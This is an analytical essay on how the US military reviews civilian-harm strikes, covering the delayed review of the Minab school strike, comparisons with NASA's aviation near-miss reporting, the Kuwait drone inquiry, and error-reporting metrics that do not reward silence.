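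The American military normally assesses a noteworthy strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages were finished within a week of the strike on the Minab school and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July 2026, four months later, nobody had ordered the third stage.

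A US official told CNN that a separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the case needed an independent inquiry by people outside Central Command and any agency with a role in the strike. This concern is reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the outdated target data and would have been examining its own mistake. But CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at once, and that the DIA's findings could have been used as evidence without determining who was at fault. The conflict of interest is a good reason not to give the DIA the final judgment, but a weaker reason to go without its analysis.

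The official explanation also doesn't account for the secrecy. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The official said that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The full history may have needed that time, but Central Command could have issued a one-page warning about old target records without waiting for it. Air-accident investigators routinely issue urgent recommendations long before they finish a report.

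Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the inquiry found an accumulation of small failures, not a single catastrophic decision. Sharing findings early is especially useful in such a case because each office can start fixing its own part. Palantir changed Maven after the strike, so some of the lessons did reach the company.

Fear of blame may have contributed to the Minab decision. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of that episode. No public document confirms that the episode influenced the decision, and the official explanation could be sincere. Even so, other analysts could easily conclude that signing an unwelcome finding would endanger their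 careers.

The findings also became a political issue. In July, Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release them within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the defense secretary's advisers intended to wait until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and it had published no report by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of its completion. A deadline counted from the strike would be stricter, because the Pentagon can put this one off by calling the investigation unfinished.

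### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

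The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. Analysts may call the author for details. They then remove the names and other identifying information.
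3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can correct it.
4. The anonymous report goes into a public database.

In return, the regulator does not use the report against its author. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the author reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a danger exists but not how common it is.

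A similar office for targeting would need staff with security clearances who don't answer to the commanders of the units submitting reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect, since only three people might have been able to write a report about a particular drone on a particular night. The moral situation also differs, because a pilot who reports a near miss has usually shared the danger, whereas a drone crew that nearly hits a wedding has endangered only other people. Without a promise of confidentiality, which may seem too generous to that crew, nobody may learn of the near miss until another crew attacks a wedding.

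### Discipline and candour

People who expect an investigation to lead to punishment have a reason to tell investigators little. Military staff told McNerney and colleagues that they were apprehensive about investigations, and several reports written for learning had recommended discipline. A force can reduce this conflict between learning and discipline by running two inquiries, as the US Air Force does after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements to punish them, while a separate board collects evidence for legal and public use.

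The confidential inquiry into a strike should not keep the system's logs from prosecutors, who could use them to learn whether a commander knowingly waived warnings about old intelligence. Confidentiality also should not cover deliberate or reckless attacks, which states have a duty to investigate. Some witnesses will stay silent because they are unsure whether this exception applies to them, but losing their testimony is better than letting confidentiality shield a war crime.

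An inquiry that leaves out discipline may still not be useful, as a missed engagement in Kuwait shows. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone that radar had not detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, about 20 minutes after loudspeakers announced an "all clear". IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the Army's inquiry looked for facts and did not try to establish wrongdoing. Some soldiers spoke frankly under oath about weak defences. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* adds that, before the war, soldiers had seen intelligence that the site was on an Iranian target list.

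The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. According to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), this conflicts with some of the sworn statements, and the investigation's nearly 400 pages contain little about what to improve. More than 50 of those pages are blanked out, so they may contain lessons that the public cannot see. An obvious subject for such lessons is what the "all clear" meant. If it meant only that the radar showed nothing, soldiers needed to know that the radar could miss a drone. One of the wounded officers has asked for an outside investigation, which would at least stop the Army from judging its own preparations.

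### Measures that do not reward silence

If commanders earn praise for a low number of reported errors, the easiest way to improve their record is to stop looking for errors. Checking a random sample of the attacks that the force recorded as harmless gives a better measure, because commanders cannot improve the result by discouraging reports. Suppose investigators choose 50 of 1,000 such attacks at random, visit the sites or telephone local people, and find that five harmed civilians. That suggests about 100 harmful attacks among the 1,000, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 220.

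Comparing two incomplete lists of harmful strikes can also help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the military confirms 40 harmful strikes and an independent group confirms 100, with 20 on both lists. The military has found a fifth of the group's cases. If it has also found a fifth of all cases, there are about 200 in total, of which about 80 are on neither list. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If the military learned of many cases from the group, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

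Headquarters should set a goal of reducing casualties but not near-miss reports, because a rise in these reports during the first year usually means that people have begun to trust the reporting system. It can track how many days pass before other units receive a warning, what share of fixes have passed a test, and how often an error recurs after a fix. Someone outside the command should also check a sample of the records behind these figures, because an officer can mark a recommendation as closed without carrying it out.
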